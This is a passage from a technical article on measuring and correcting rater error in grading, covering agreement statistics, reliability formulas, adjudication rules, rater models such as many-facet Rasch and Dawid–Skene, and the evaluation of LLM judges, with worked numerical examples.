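Adding scored examples to a prompt does not necessarily correct a model's tendency to avoid extreme scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) tested language models that score clinical drawings from 0 to 5. Adding 30 scored examples reduced the average error from 0.67 to 0.56 points, but the model still scored nearly half of the drawings that deserved a 5 too low and about 60% of those that deserved a 0 too high. A shortage of extreme examples does not explain these errors, because the prompt included five examples for each score.

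### When a model can be more accurate than its raters

A rater's expected squared error is b² + σ², where b is the rater's bias and σ² is the variance of the rater's random errors. A model's expected squared error is approximately

B² + U + V

Here B is the bias the model learned from the labels, U is the part of the true score it cannot predict from the text, and V is the estimation error that shrinks with more data. The model is more accurate than every individual rater if this sum is smaller than the best rater's b² + σ².

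Suppose the best rater has no bias and a random error variance of 0.5. A model with B = 0.3, U = 0.2 and V = 0.05 has a squared error of 0.34, which is lower than the rater's. If B rises to 0.6, the model's squared error rises to 0.61, which is higher than the rater's. Collecting more responses with the same bias would not bring it below the rater's.

Individual raters' biases do not always add up to a biased model. If one rater is a point too severe, another is a point too lenient, and each grades a random half of the responses, their biases cancel and B is zero. This helps explain why Snow and colleagues (2008) found that a system trained on several non-experts' labels outperformed, on average, one trained on a single expert's labels. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) cites this result.

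Classifiers can benefit in a similar way. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) explains that a model can outperform the experts who trained it if the experts' errors are uncorrelated and the model always gives its most likely output, which works like a vote among the experts. The experts' most common answer must also be correct, so this fails if most of them make the same mistake.

Evidence that a model grades better than human raters usually comes from comparing both with other human grades. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), automated graders outperformed human raters on every metric for French certification essays. The reference scores were combinations of human grades, so if those raters shared a bias, a grader that had learned it would have an advantage.

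## Measuring the noise and deciding how many grades to collect

A project can estimate how large its raters' random errors are only if several people grade some of the same responses. The simplest summary is the percentage of responses on which raters agree, but it depends heavily on how common each grade is. In the two invented sets below, two raters decide whether each of 100 responses should lose a point for a factual error.

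| | Errors are rare | Errors are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters deduct the point | 1 | 47 |
| Only rater A deducts it | 3 | 3 |
| Only rater B deducts it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither deducts it | 93 | 47 |
| **Agreement** | 94% | 94% |
| **Kappa** | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| **AC1** | 0.94 | 0.88 |

When errors are rare, each rater deducts a point only four times, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92% of responses. At least one rater deducted the point on seven responses, but both did so on only one. The low kappa therefore reflects disagreement about which responses contain errors, but it rests on very few cases. If both raters had deducted the point on two of the six disputed responses, kappa would be 0.58. AC1, Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement differently and stays high.

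*Exposía* (2026), a study of grading research proposals and peer feedback, found the same instability in criteria that penalize rare errors. In another case, every submission contained the required metadata, and all the disagreements came from one rater who misapplied the check. If one rater correctly gives every submission the same mark, kappa is 0 however often the other rater agrees.

Easy decisions can also make a language model look more consistent than it is on hard ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged the same response against the same criterion three times. Pairs of verdicts matched 94.9% of the time on average across three datasets. For criteria that between 10% and 90% of responses met, they matched 88.9% of the time.

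Agreement statistics also depend on the length of the grading scale. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the large American testing organization ETS, explains that short scales tend to raise exact agreement but lower QWK. So no single threshold for "good agreement" suits every test.

### Agreement caused by a shared bias

Suppose each grade is the sum of the response's quality (variance 0.5), the raters' shared preference for long responses (0.3) and each rater's independent error (0.2). Two raters' grades then correlate at 0.80, although quality accounts for only half of the variance in each grade. With more raters, the reliability of the average grade approaches 1, but quality never accounts for more than 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, of the average's variance.

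High agreement therefore doesn't establish that raters are using the rubric as its authors intended, as ETS also notes.

### The intraclass correlation

Researchers often estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). They split the variance of single grades into differences between responses, differences in severity between raters, and a residual. For one randomly chosen rater,

ICC(1) = V_response / (V_response + V_rater + V_residual)

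and for the average of k raters,

ICC(k) = V_response / (V_response + (V_rater + V_residual)/k)

Some versions leave out V_rater. This is reasonable if the same raters grade every response, because a severe rater then lowers all the labels equally. If different raters grade different responses, differences in severity change the order of the labels, so V_rater belongs in the error.

The documentation for the ASAP essays doesn't specify which design applied. Uto calculated reliability both ways and found differences below 0.0001 on every prompt. But ASAP doesn't identify individual raters, so this comparison could detect only a gap between the average first grade and the average second grade.

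An ICC also depends on how much the responses differ. If error variance is 0.5 and true-score variance is 0.5, the ICC for one rater is 0.50. If adding some very good and very bad responses raises true-score variance to 1.5, the ICC rises to 0.75 with the same raters. The standard error of measurement, which is the square root of the error variance, stays at 0.71 points, so it is worth reporting alongside the ICC.

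### What each extra rater adds

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k grades when one rater's reliability is ρ:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.50, two raters reach a reliability of 1.0/1.5 = 0.67, four reach 2.0/2.5 = 0.80, and eight reach 4.0/4.5 = 0.89. Reaching 0.90 takes nine raters. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors.

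For essays, 0.50 is a realistic starting value for one rater's reliability. *The Grabovsky Curve*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, reports that essay studies have often found as much variation between raters as between examinees, which implies a reliability of 0.50 or less. In the Chinese entrance examination, one rater's reliability was 0.52.

English exam boards usually pay for one detailed mark per essay. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested whether several quick marks would work better. Ten experienced markers graded 150 essays from a national English exam that students usually take at 16, with five markers grading each essay. They chose one level for content and organization and another for technical accuracy, but didn't decide on an exact mark within each level.

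| Marks per essay | Reliability | Correlation with a similar essay by the same student | Hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quick mark | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| 2 quick marks | 0.78 | 0.68 | 104 |
| 3 quick marks | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| 4 quick marks | 0.87 | 0.73 | 209 |
| 5 quick marks | 0.90 | 0.73 | 261 |
| 1 detailed mark | not measured | 0.63 | 149 |

The reliabilities closely follow the Spearman–Brown formula, but they come from a statistical model of the marks, so their agreement with it is not an independent test. The correlations with the second essay are a better check. If extra marks only remove random error, these correlations should grow with the square root of reliability, from 0.62 to 0.69, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. The observed values are within about 0.01 of these predictions.

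Excluding training time, three quick marks took about as long as one detailed mark, and they predicted the second essay significantly better. A single quick mark predicted it almost as well as a detailed one. However, the detailed marks came from the real 2019 exam, while the quick marks came from a less pressured experiment. Some markers worried that the quick method gave too little detail about each essay.

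### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory accounts for several sources of error at once. A team has several raters grade a sample of responses to several tasks, then estimates how much variance comes from each source. It uses these estimates to calculate the reliability of designs it has not tried. ETS recommends grading such a sample at least twice, even if the program plans to use only one rating per response. Both the responses and the raters should be representative.

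The variances in this example are invented:

| Source of variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Students: some write better on every task | 0.40 |
| Tasks: some are harder | 0.04 |
| Student and task: a student does unusually well or badly on one task | 0.20 |
| Raters: some are more severe | 0.06 |
| Residual | 0.30 |

What counts as error depends on the purpose of the score. A label for training an AI grader should describe one response, so the first three sources, which total 0.64, are part of the true score. A school that wants to know how well a student writes in general has to count task effects as error.

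With t tasks per student and r raters per response, and new raters for every response, the two reliabilities are:

Response: 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36/r)

Student: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.24/t + 0.36/(t·r))

| Design | Grades per student | Reliability for one response | Reliability for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 rater | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 1 task, 2 raters | 2 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 2 tasks, 1 rater each | 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
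| 1 task, 4 raters | 4 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 2 tasks, 2 raters each | 4 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 4 tasks, 1 rater each | 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

With four grades to collect, having four raters grade one task gives the best label for a response, while having one rater grade each of four tasks gives the best score for a student. With only one task, no number of raters could raise the reliability of the student's score above 0.40/0.64 = 0.625. These projections are only as accurate as the variance estimates, and an estimate of rater variance from three or four raters is very rough.

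### More raters or more responses

Suppose a project can collect 10,000 grades for training and has plenty of ungraded responses. A linear model's estimation error is roughly proportional to (U + σ²/k) divided by the number of graded responses. Here U is again the unpredictable part of the true score, σ² is the error variance of one grade, and k is the number of grades per response.

With U = 0.2 and σ² = 0.5, grading 10,000 responses once gives 0.7/10,000 = 0.00007. Grading 5,000 responses twice gives 0.45/5,000 = 0.00009, so grading each response once is better. This agrees with Loukina and colleagues' results for spoken answers, most of which were graded once.

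When responses are more expensive, it makes sense to collect more grades for each one. If a response costs as much as c grades, the best number of grades per response is about √(cσ²/U), with a minimum of one. At c = 4, this is about three. The calculation covers only random errors.

Very noisy labels can still make the required training set too large to be practical. ETS reports that in its applications, models were nearly always too inaccurate to use when QWK between human raters was below 0.60.

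In testing, grading many responses once each is also the most efficient way to estimate an average. Suppose an AI grader's own errors have a variance of 0.3, and a team that can collect 1,000 grades wants to know whether the grader is too lenient on average. Grading 1,000 responses once each gives a standard error of √(0.8/1,000) = 0.028 points, while grading 250 responses four times each gives √(0.425/250) = 0.041 points.

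However, with only one human grade per response, a team cannot separate the AI grader's errors from the raters'. The differences between its scores and the labels have a variance of 0.8 whether the grader contributes 0.3 of it or 0.7. Independent second grades on a random subset let the team estimate σ², which it also needs to calculate the highest agreement an AI grader could achieve. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of language models' advice, recommends that crowdsourced extensions have more than one rater grade at least 20% of responses.

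Several grades per response are worth collecting when the team wants to find ambiguous responses or study the raters themselves. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response to separate response quality from rater error. They add that different groups of raters must grade some of the same responses, because otherwise the groups are hard to compare.

The work should also be spread over many raters. With the invented severity variance of 0.06, having one rater grade the whole test set adds a standard error of 0.24 points to the average, no matter how many responses the set contains. Dividing the work equally among ten raters reduces this to 0.08.

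### Double scoring and third raters

In double scoring, two raters grade the same response independently. US state testing programs typically double-score 10 to 20% of open-ended responses, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*. If the two grades differ by more than a set amount, many programs ask a third person to decide the score, a step called adjudication. Small research teams use similar rules. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* reports that both its authors graded all 4,134 responses, and that their rules required a discussion only when two scores differed by at least two points.

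Such rules can direct attention to the wrong responses. Suppose a response deserves a 3, and each rater independently gives it a 3 with probability 0.6, a 2 with probability 0.2 and a 4 with probability 0.2:

| First two grades | Probability | Error in their average | Third rater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 3 | 36% | None | No |
| A 3 and either a 2 or a 4 | 48% | Half a point | No |
| Both 2, or both 4 | 8% | One point | No |
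| A 2 and a 4 | 8% | None | Yes |

The third rater sees only responses whose first two errors already cancel out. If the new grade replaces whichever original grade is farther from it, the label gets worse. When the original grades are 2 and 4, a third grade of 4 changes the label from 3 to 4, and a third grade of 3 changes it to 2.5 or 3.5. Averaging all three grades would add less error, giving 3.33 in the first case and 3 in the second.

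Real raters also make larger mistakes, and a third grade helps if one of the first two raters overlooked a page. But a third rater never sees a response on which the first two made the same mistake, even if the rule also sends one-point gaps to a third rater. ETS cites Cohen's 2015 conference paper on the "third rater fallacy" when it warns that discarding the discrepant grade is sometimes a mistake. In one of ETS's case studies, averaging all three ratings produced the most accurate and reliable scores.

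In *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, Hill (2001) tested adjudication rules on data from Pennsylvania, where more than 1,500 students each wrote four essays. Two teams of three scorers graded every essay on five aspects of writing. Because every essay already had a third grade, Hill could apply different rules and compare the two teams' results.

Adjudicating every disagreement required a third grade for 79% of papers. The correlation between the teams' total scores stayed at 0.85, and the share of papers that one team passed and the other failed fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging three grades on every paper should have raised the correlation to about 0.89. Adjudication probably achieved less because the third grade was mostly used to choose between the first two instead of being averaged with them.

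Basing decisions on more writing helped more than adjudication did. When Hill combined three papers per student, the two teams made different pass/fail decisions for 8 to 9% of students, with or without adjudication. Both teams read the same papers, so this improvement came from averaging more grades and does not include the benefit of sampling more tasks.

Other evidence also suggests that adjudication alone is not enough for quality control. *When raters disagree, then what* (Myford and Wolfe, 2002) studied a 1997 session of an English speaking test and concluded that third-rater procedures can miss unusual ratings. It recommends adding fit analysis, which compares grades with a statistical model's predictions and flags suspicious patterns for expert review.

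Adjudication can also change how raters behave. Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, argues that raters who risk retraining or dismissal for disagreeing will try to guess the consensus. They agree more often, but their grades become less independent, so a second grade adds less information, and none if the two raters always give identical grades.

Double-scoring only some responses also raises a question of fairness. Palermo describes two students who write equally good responses. One response gets a 0 from one rater and a 1 from another, and a supervisor settles on 1. The other gets a 0 from its only rater, and that score stands. Palermo recommends either double-scoring every response and resolving disagreements, or adjusting scores statistically.

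### Reliability coefficients for LLM judges

Developers have begun to apply reliability coefficients from educational testing to LLM judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that some of these coefficients reveal little about the judge. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently a checklist of K yes/no criteria ranks responses:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

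Here pⱼ is the share of responses that the judge marks as meeting criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for differences between judges because all the data came from one judge using one prompt.

Zhu built 210 short science answers from known pieces of content, so the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.72% of individual criteria. Zhu calculated each statistic from the model's verdicts and again from the correct ones. For statistics that needed a pass mark, Zhu set it at five criteria.

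| Statistic | Model's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1.000 |

A perfect judge would therefore have appeared no more reliable than this one. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it does not estimate the probability of a correct decision. The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance variation in which criteria were drawn as error, even when every verdict is correct.

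In simulations with the same 4.72% error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the responses were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. It was almost the same for a judge with a 10% error rate (0.451) and one with a 20% error rate on a more varied set (0.457). Errors that occur together can raise KR-20. If the model's errors had been independent, it would have averaged 0.470 instead of 0.522.

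The experiment used one model and answers that repeated sentences from the checklist, so its error rate may not apply to ordinary grading. The main argument doesn't depend on that rate, because no formula can isolate a judge's contribution from data in which the judge never varies. Zhu also reports that only one of four closely related papers interpreted a low reliability coefficient as evidence that a model was unfit to judge.

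Asking the same model the same question twice can produce a perfect reliability coefficient even if the scores are inaccurate. In a pilot with 20 responses, the model gave identical scores both times. Zhu proposes having the model grade every response under several wordings of the instructions to measure how much the wording affects the scores. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In simulated studies with a true reliability of about 0.86, most estimates fell between 0.67 and 0.99.

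To measure accuracy, a team needs correct labels for at least some responses. Comparing the model's grades with correct labels in Zhu's data showed that the model accepted 10.4% of the criteria that an answer did not meet but rejected only 0.1% of those it did. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer can start by rewriting those five.

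## Models that separate response quality from rater behavior

Testing programs rarely have correct labels for more than a small sample of their responses. For the rest, they can fit a statistical model that jointly estimates the quality of each response and the habits of each rater. If a rater gives lower grades than colleagues give the same responses, the model attributes the gap to the rater and raises its quality estimates for other responses that the rater graded. Agreement statistics don't allow this correction because, as the Center for Assessment points out, they don't show how much rater error there is or what kind.

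Item response models, which come from educational testing, place quality on a continuous scale. The Dawid–Skene model, which comes from medical statistics, assumes that each response belongs to one of several categories, such as pass or fail.

### The many-facet Rasch model

John Michael Linacre introduced the many-facet Rasch model in 1989, and it is still among the most popular models of raters. For one rater grading a response on one criterion, it has the form

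ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of grade k − 1. θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ describes how hard it is to move from grade k − 1 to grade k. θ, δ, ρ and τₖ are all in logits, so raising severity by one logit changes the odds exactly as much as lowering quality by one logit.

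As an example, take a scale from 1 to 4 with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, and two criteria that both have a difficulty of 0. A rater with a severity of 1 gives a response a 2 on one criterion and a 3 on the other. The best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected grades add up to the observed total of 5. This happens when θ − ρ = 0, so θ = 1. The model then predicts how a rater of average severity would grade the same response:

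| Rater | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (ρ = 1) | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 2.50 |
| Average (ρ = 0) | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 2.98 |

The adjusted score, often called the fair average, is 2.98 instead of 2.50. The adjustment depends on the quality of the response. For an excellent response with θ = 4, the same rater's severity lowers the score by only 0.17 points, because most raters would give it a 4.

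The adjustment corrects for the rater's known severity but not for the random error in the two grades. In this example, the standard error of θ is about one logit, as large as the correction.

Raters can also differ in how they use the scale, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater a separate set of thresholds. A rater with strong centrality has outer thresholds that are far apart, so a response must be exceptionally good to get the top grade and exceptionally bad to get the lowest. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds therefore measures centrality.

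### Consistency parameters

The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, so it gives a careless rater's grade as much weight as a careful one's. If the same raters give two responses the same total grade, the model assigns both responses the same quality, no matter which rater gave which grade.

Robitzsch and Steinfeld (2018), in *Item Response Models for Human Ratings*, describe a more general model that multiplies quality by a consistency parameter a for each rater:

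ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = a·θ − bₖ

Here bₖ combines the criterion's difficulty, the rater's severity and the threshold. One extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher grade by 4.5 for a rater with a = 1.5, but by only 1.6 for a rater with a = 0.5, whose grades therefore follow quality much less closely.

The model weights each grade by the rater's value of a. If the first rater gives a response a 4 and the second gives it a 2, the weighted average is (1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2)/2 = 3.5. If they give another response the same grades the other way round, its weighted average is 2.5. The basic model would treat the two responses as equally good.

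Robitzsch and Steinfeld argue that equal weights are also a choice, and that models with consistency parameters almost always fit real ratings better. Supporters of the basic model value measurement invariance, which Eckes describes in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). When the basic model fits the data, the estimated quality of a response does not depend on which raters graded it, and a rater's estimated severity does not depend on which responses the rater received. Equal weights also protect a rater who notices something that colleagues miss. A model with consistency parameters would treat that rater's correct but unusual grades as unreliable and give them less weight.

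### The hierarchical rater model

When θ represents a student's ability and several raters grade the same piece of work, the basic model also wrongly treats each grade as independent evidence about the student. If twenty raters grade one essay, the model's estimate of the student's writing ability will appear very precise, even though the student may have been lucky with the topic.

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, correct this by modeling the grade in two stages. The student's ability first determines the probability of each possible ideal rating, which is the grade that an unbiased and perfectly consistent rater would give the response. The raters' actual grades then scatter around this ideal rating, ξ:

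P(grade k) ∝ exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²)

The rater's bias is φ, which is negative for a severe rater, and ψ measures how much the rater's grades vary. Adding raters makes the estimate of ξ, the ideal rating, more certain. But even if the ideal ratings were known, some uncertainty about the student's proficiency would remain, and only more tasks can reduce it.

Patz and colleagues applied the model to a Florida mathematics test in which 557 fifth-graders answered 11 questions. Thirty-eight raters graded the answers, and each answer received six grades. The most severe rater had a bias of −0.64 and a variability of 0.66. If an answer's ideal rating is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the formula implies that this rater has a 52% chance of giving it a 1 and a 38% chance of giving it a 2. Another rater, with no bias and a variability of 0.48, would have an 81% chance of giving it a 2.

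Patz and colleagues show results for five of the students. With three questions and two grades per answer, the 95% intervals for these students' abilities were 2.47 logits wide on average. Using all 11 questions narrowed the average to 1.71, but increasing the grades per answer from two to six only reduced it to 1.69. Two of the five intervals became wider, which the researchers suggest may be partly because raters in different parts of the study disagreed about the answers.

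The hierarchical model fitted the Florida data far better than the many-facet model. It improved by more than 20,000 points on a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, and a difference of 10 points usually counts as strong evidence. However, the many-facet model in this comparison had no consistency parameters, so some of the improvement may come from allowing raters to differ in consistency. The comparison does not show how much the ideal ratings contributed.

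Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that rater effects made estimates of student ability substantially less accurate. The hierarchical model was consistently more accurate than an item response model without rater parameters, and two ratings per response gave better estimates than one.

A project that needs a label for each response can use the estimated ideal rating. But the hierarchical model does not correct for halo, because it treats one rater's grades for several tasks or criteria as separate evidence even if a single impression influenced them all. Robitzsch and Steinfeld describe an extension of the many-facet model with a term for each combination of student and rater, which can capture the effect of such an impression.

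### Adjusting the rankings of OpenAI's summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to 6,312 of OpenAI's ratings of news summaries, in which 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources on four dimensions. Most of the sources were language models, and the others included human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. At least two raters graded 371 of the summaries, and their agreement, measured by QWK, was between 0.31 and 0.50.

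Among the language models, T5, a large model trained on example summaries, had the highest average raw rating. Another model trained on examples ranked second, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback ranked third. After adjustment for rater severity and centrality, the 6.7-billion-parameter model ranked first and a smaller human-feedback model ranked second, both above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the 6.7-billion-parameter model's raw average was too low because severe raters, including one with strong centrality, had graded it.

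This explanation is doubtful because most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on. A severe rater would therefore have lowered all the sources' averages by similar amounts, leaving their ranking nearly unchanged. Part of the change also appeared in an item response model with no rater parameters, which moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second.

The separate models for the 19 sources may also set the zero point of the quality scale differently, which would make their estimates hard to compare. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with source as a factor but could not estimate it. They describe the study as a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of model can change which system appears best, but it does not establish that the adjusted ranking is correct.

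### The Dawid–Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the correct entries. Their model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, which has a row for each correct label and a column for each label the rater might give. Each cell is the probability that the rater gives the column's label when the row's label is correct.

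The algorithm repeatedly uses its current estimates of the correct labels to calculate the confusion matrices, then uses the matrices to improve those estimates. In the invented example below, three raters pass or fail five responses.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Initial probability of deserving a pass | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | 0.96 |
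| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | pass | fail | fail | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The starting probability that a response deserves a pass is the share of raters who passed it. For the five responses, these probabilities add up to 2.33, so the estimated share that deserve a pass is 2.33/5 = 0.467.

**Confusion matrices.** Rater A passed responses 1, 2 and 5. Their probabilities of deserving a pass total 1.00 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 2.00, out of 2.33 for all five responses. Rater A's estimated probability of passing a response that deserves it is therefore 2.00/2.33 = 0.857. The same three responses have probabilities of deserving a fail that total 0 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.00, out of 2.67, so rater A passes a response that deserves to fail with probability 0.375. The same calculation for all three raters gives:

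| Rater | Passes a response that deserves a pass | Passes a response that deserves a fail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.857 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.714 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.571 | 0.250 |

The probabilities of a fail are one minus these values.

**New label estimates.** Rater A passed response 5, and raters B and C failed it. The model compares two products:

Deserves a pass: 0.467 × 0.857 × 0.286 × 0.429 = 0.049

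Deserves a fail: 0.533 × 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.750 = 0.131

The new probability that response 5 deserves a pass is 0.049/(0.049 + 0.131) = 0.27.

Responses 3 and 5 each received one pass and two fails, but the model now gives response 3 a higher probability of deserving a fail than response 5. Raters A and B failed response 3, while B and C failed response 5. A fail from C is weaker evidence than one from A, because C also fails 43% of the responses that deserve a pass.

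The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, which Dawid and Skene call slow but sure. A second round moves the five probabilities to 0.98, 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.27. Four of these are close to 0 or 1, but they come from only 15 grades, which is too few to take them at face value.

The model can also overturn a majority vote. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two weak raters choose category 1 and a stronger rater chooses category 2, which is correct for 80% of all items. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. If both categories were equally common, the probability would be 0.34, so the stronger rater's vote would still outweigh the other two.

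A biased rater can still provide useful information, because the model accounts for the bias when interpreting that rater's labels. But if a rater chooses category 1 for 90% of items regardless of the correct answer, those labels have no effect on the estimates. Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on crowdsourced labels for the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 labels per item. It assigned most items a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Collecting the crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

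### Confusion matrices for ordered grades

The Dawid–Skene model works with any number of categories but ignores their order. On a five-point scale, each rater's matrix has 25 cells, and 20 of them have to be estimated. The model does not assume that a rater will confuse a 4 with a 5 more often than with a 1, so this pattern has to be estimated from the data. If few responses deserve a 1, the estimates in the first row of the matrix will be very uncertain.

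The hierarchical rater model needs much less data because it describes the whole matrix with two numbers, bias and variability. However, it cannot represent centrality, since the bias is the same at every level. Patz and colleagues suggest letting the bias vary by level, so that the model could represent a central rater, who is too generous with poor responses and too harsh with good ones.

Robitzsch and Steinfeld describe an intermediate version by Lawrence DeCarlo and colleagues. It gives each rater a consistency parameter and a threshold between each pair of adjacent grades, which makes five parameters in total on a five-point scale. These can represent severity and centrality but may be difficult to estimate with little data.

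### Keeping disagreements between groups

Both the hierarchical model and the Dawid–Skene model assume that each response has one correct grade. If careful raters from two backgrounds apply different standards, either model's estimated grades will usually match the larger group's standard, and the smaller group will appear inaccurate.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing one correct label per group. The model assumes that raters always give their group's label when they are paying attention, and otherwise choose a label by personal habit, regardless of the item. It estimates each group's label for each item and how often each rater pays attention (the rater's "competence").

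NUTMEG was tested on simulated data in which 150 raters, 20% of them from a minority group, gave five labels to each of 500 items. Its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one correct label per item. As disagreement between the groups became more common, the models that allow only one correct label became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG remained fairly accurate for both groups.

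The smaller a minority of raters is, the more labels per item it takes to recover its view. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its view with 92% accuracy. At 10%, even 15 were not enough, because many items had too few labels from the minority. Recruiting more raters from the minority would be cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

The simulated data followed NUTMEG's assumptions, which gave the method an advantage. On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's estimates predicted the labels of new raters better than classifiers trained on raw labels, majority votes or MACE estimates. On ratings of offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think that dividing raters by demographic group did not help there because people in the same group disagreed about what was offensive.

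For essay grading, groups based on raters' standards, such as the five schools of thought that Diederich and colleagues found among their readers, may be more useful than demographic ones. Ivey and colleagues suggest that other methods could identify groups from raters' behavior, but they did not test this. A risk of this approach is that raters who all misunderstood the same instruction would form a group, and the model would treat their mistake as a legitimate point of view.

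### Raters who share no responses

All these models depend on links between raters. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a help page for Linacre's software, gives an example in which raters 1 and 2 grade examinees 1 to 3, and raters 3 and 4 grade examinees 4 to 7. If the second group gets lower grades, its examinees may be weaker or its raters may be stricter. Adding one logit to the quality of every examinee in the second group and to the severity of both its raters leaves every θ − ρ unchanged, so both explanations fit the data equally well.

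The software still prints estimates, but infinitely many others fit the data equally well. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that only estimates within a connected group are directly comparable. Standard errors and fit statistics are unaffected, so checking them won't reveal the problem.

The best solution is to create links during grading, for example by moving some raters between panels. Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, study another method, in which most or all raters score the same small set of responses. Links can be indirect, so the model can compare raters A and C if each has scored some of the same responses as rater B.

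After grading, the analyst has to add an assumption. If the program assigned responses to panels at random, the analyst can reasonably assume that the two panels graded responses of equal average quality. If one panel graded a stronger school, this assumption would make a real difference in quality look like a difference in severity. According to Winsteps, some analysts try several assumptions and compare the results.

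A dataset that doesn't record who gave each grade, such as ASAP, cannot support any of these models.

### Raters with few grades

An inaccurate estimate of a rater's severity can make the labels worse. In the Florida data, a rater who had graded 2,651 responses had a 95% interval for bias from −0.12 to −0.06. The most severe rater had graded only 70 responses in one part of the study, and that rater's interval ran from −0.88 to −0.46. The rater was clearly severe, but it is uncertain how severe.

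A simple way to correct for severity is to subtract each rater's deviation from the overall average. In the generalizability example, the invented variances were 0.06 for differences in severity and 0.94 for the other differences between single grades. If the program assigns responses at random, the correction removes the 0.06 but adds an error of about 0.94/n, where n is the number of grades from a given rater. It therefore makes labels worse on average for raters with fewer than about 16 grades.

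A model can reduce this risk by pulling uncertain severity estimates toward the average, so that it makes only small corrections for raters with few grades and larger ones as they grade more. Comparing raters on the same responses also helps because it removes differences in response quality.

### Biases that all raters share

The many-facet model estimates each rater's severity relative to the pool of raters, so it cannot detect a bias that all raters share. If every rater became one logit more severe, the estimated quality of every response would fall by one logit, and the differences between raters would stay the same.

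The hierarchical model has the same limitation. It estimates an "ideal" rating, but Patz and colleagues acknowledge that this is essentially a consensus among the raters who graded the response. One Florida rater had a variability of 0.05, almost perfect consistency, when the analysis included only grades from one part of the study. The same rater's variability rose to 0.37 when the researchers added grades from the other parts, which changed the consensus but not the rater's own grades.

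In the Dawid–Skene model, an error shared by most raters can reverse which raters appear accurate. If most raters fail vague but correct answers, the model will estimate "fail" as the correct label, and the few raters who pass these answers will appear inaccurate. Passonneau and Carpenter make a similar point about raters who deliberately give wrong labels. The model can identify a few of them, but if there are too many, it can't determine which group is honest.

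Patz and colleagues suggest using results from qualifying tests and expert-graded responses as starting information about each rater, which would tie the scale to the experts' standard.

### Ambiguity mistaken for incompetence

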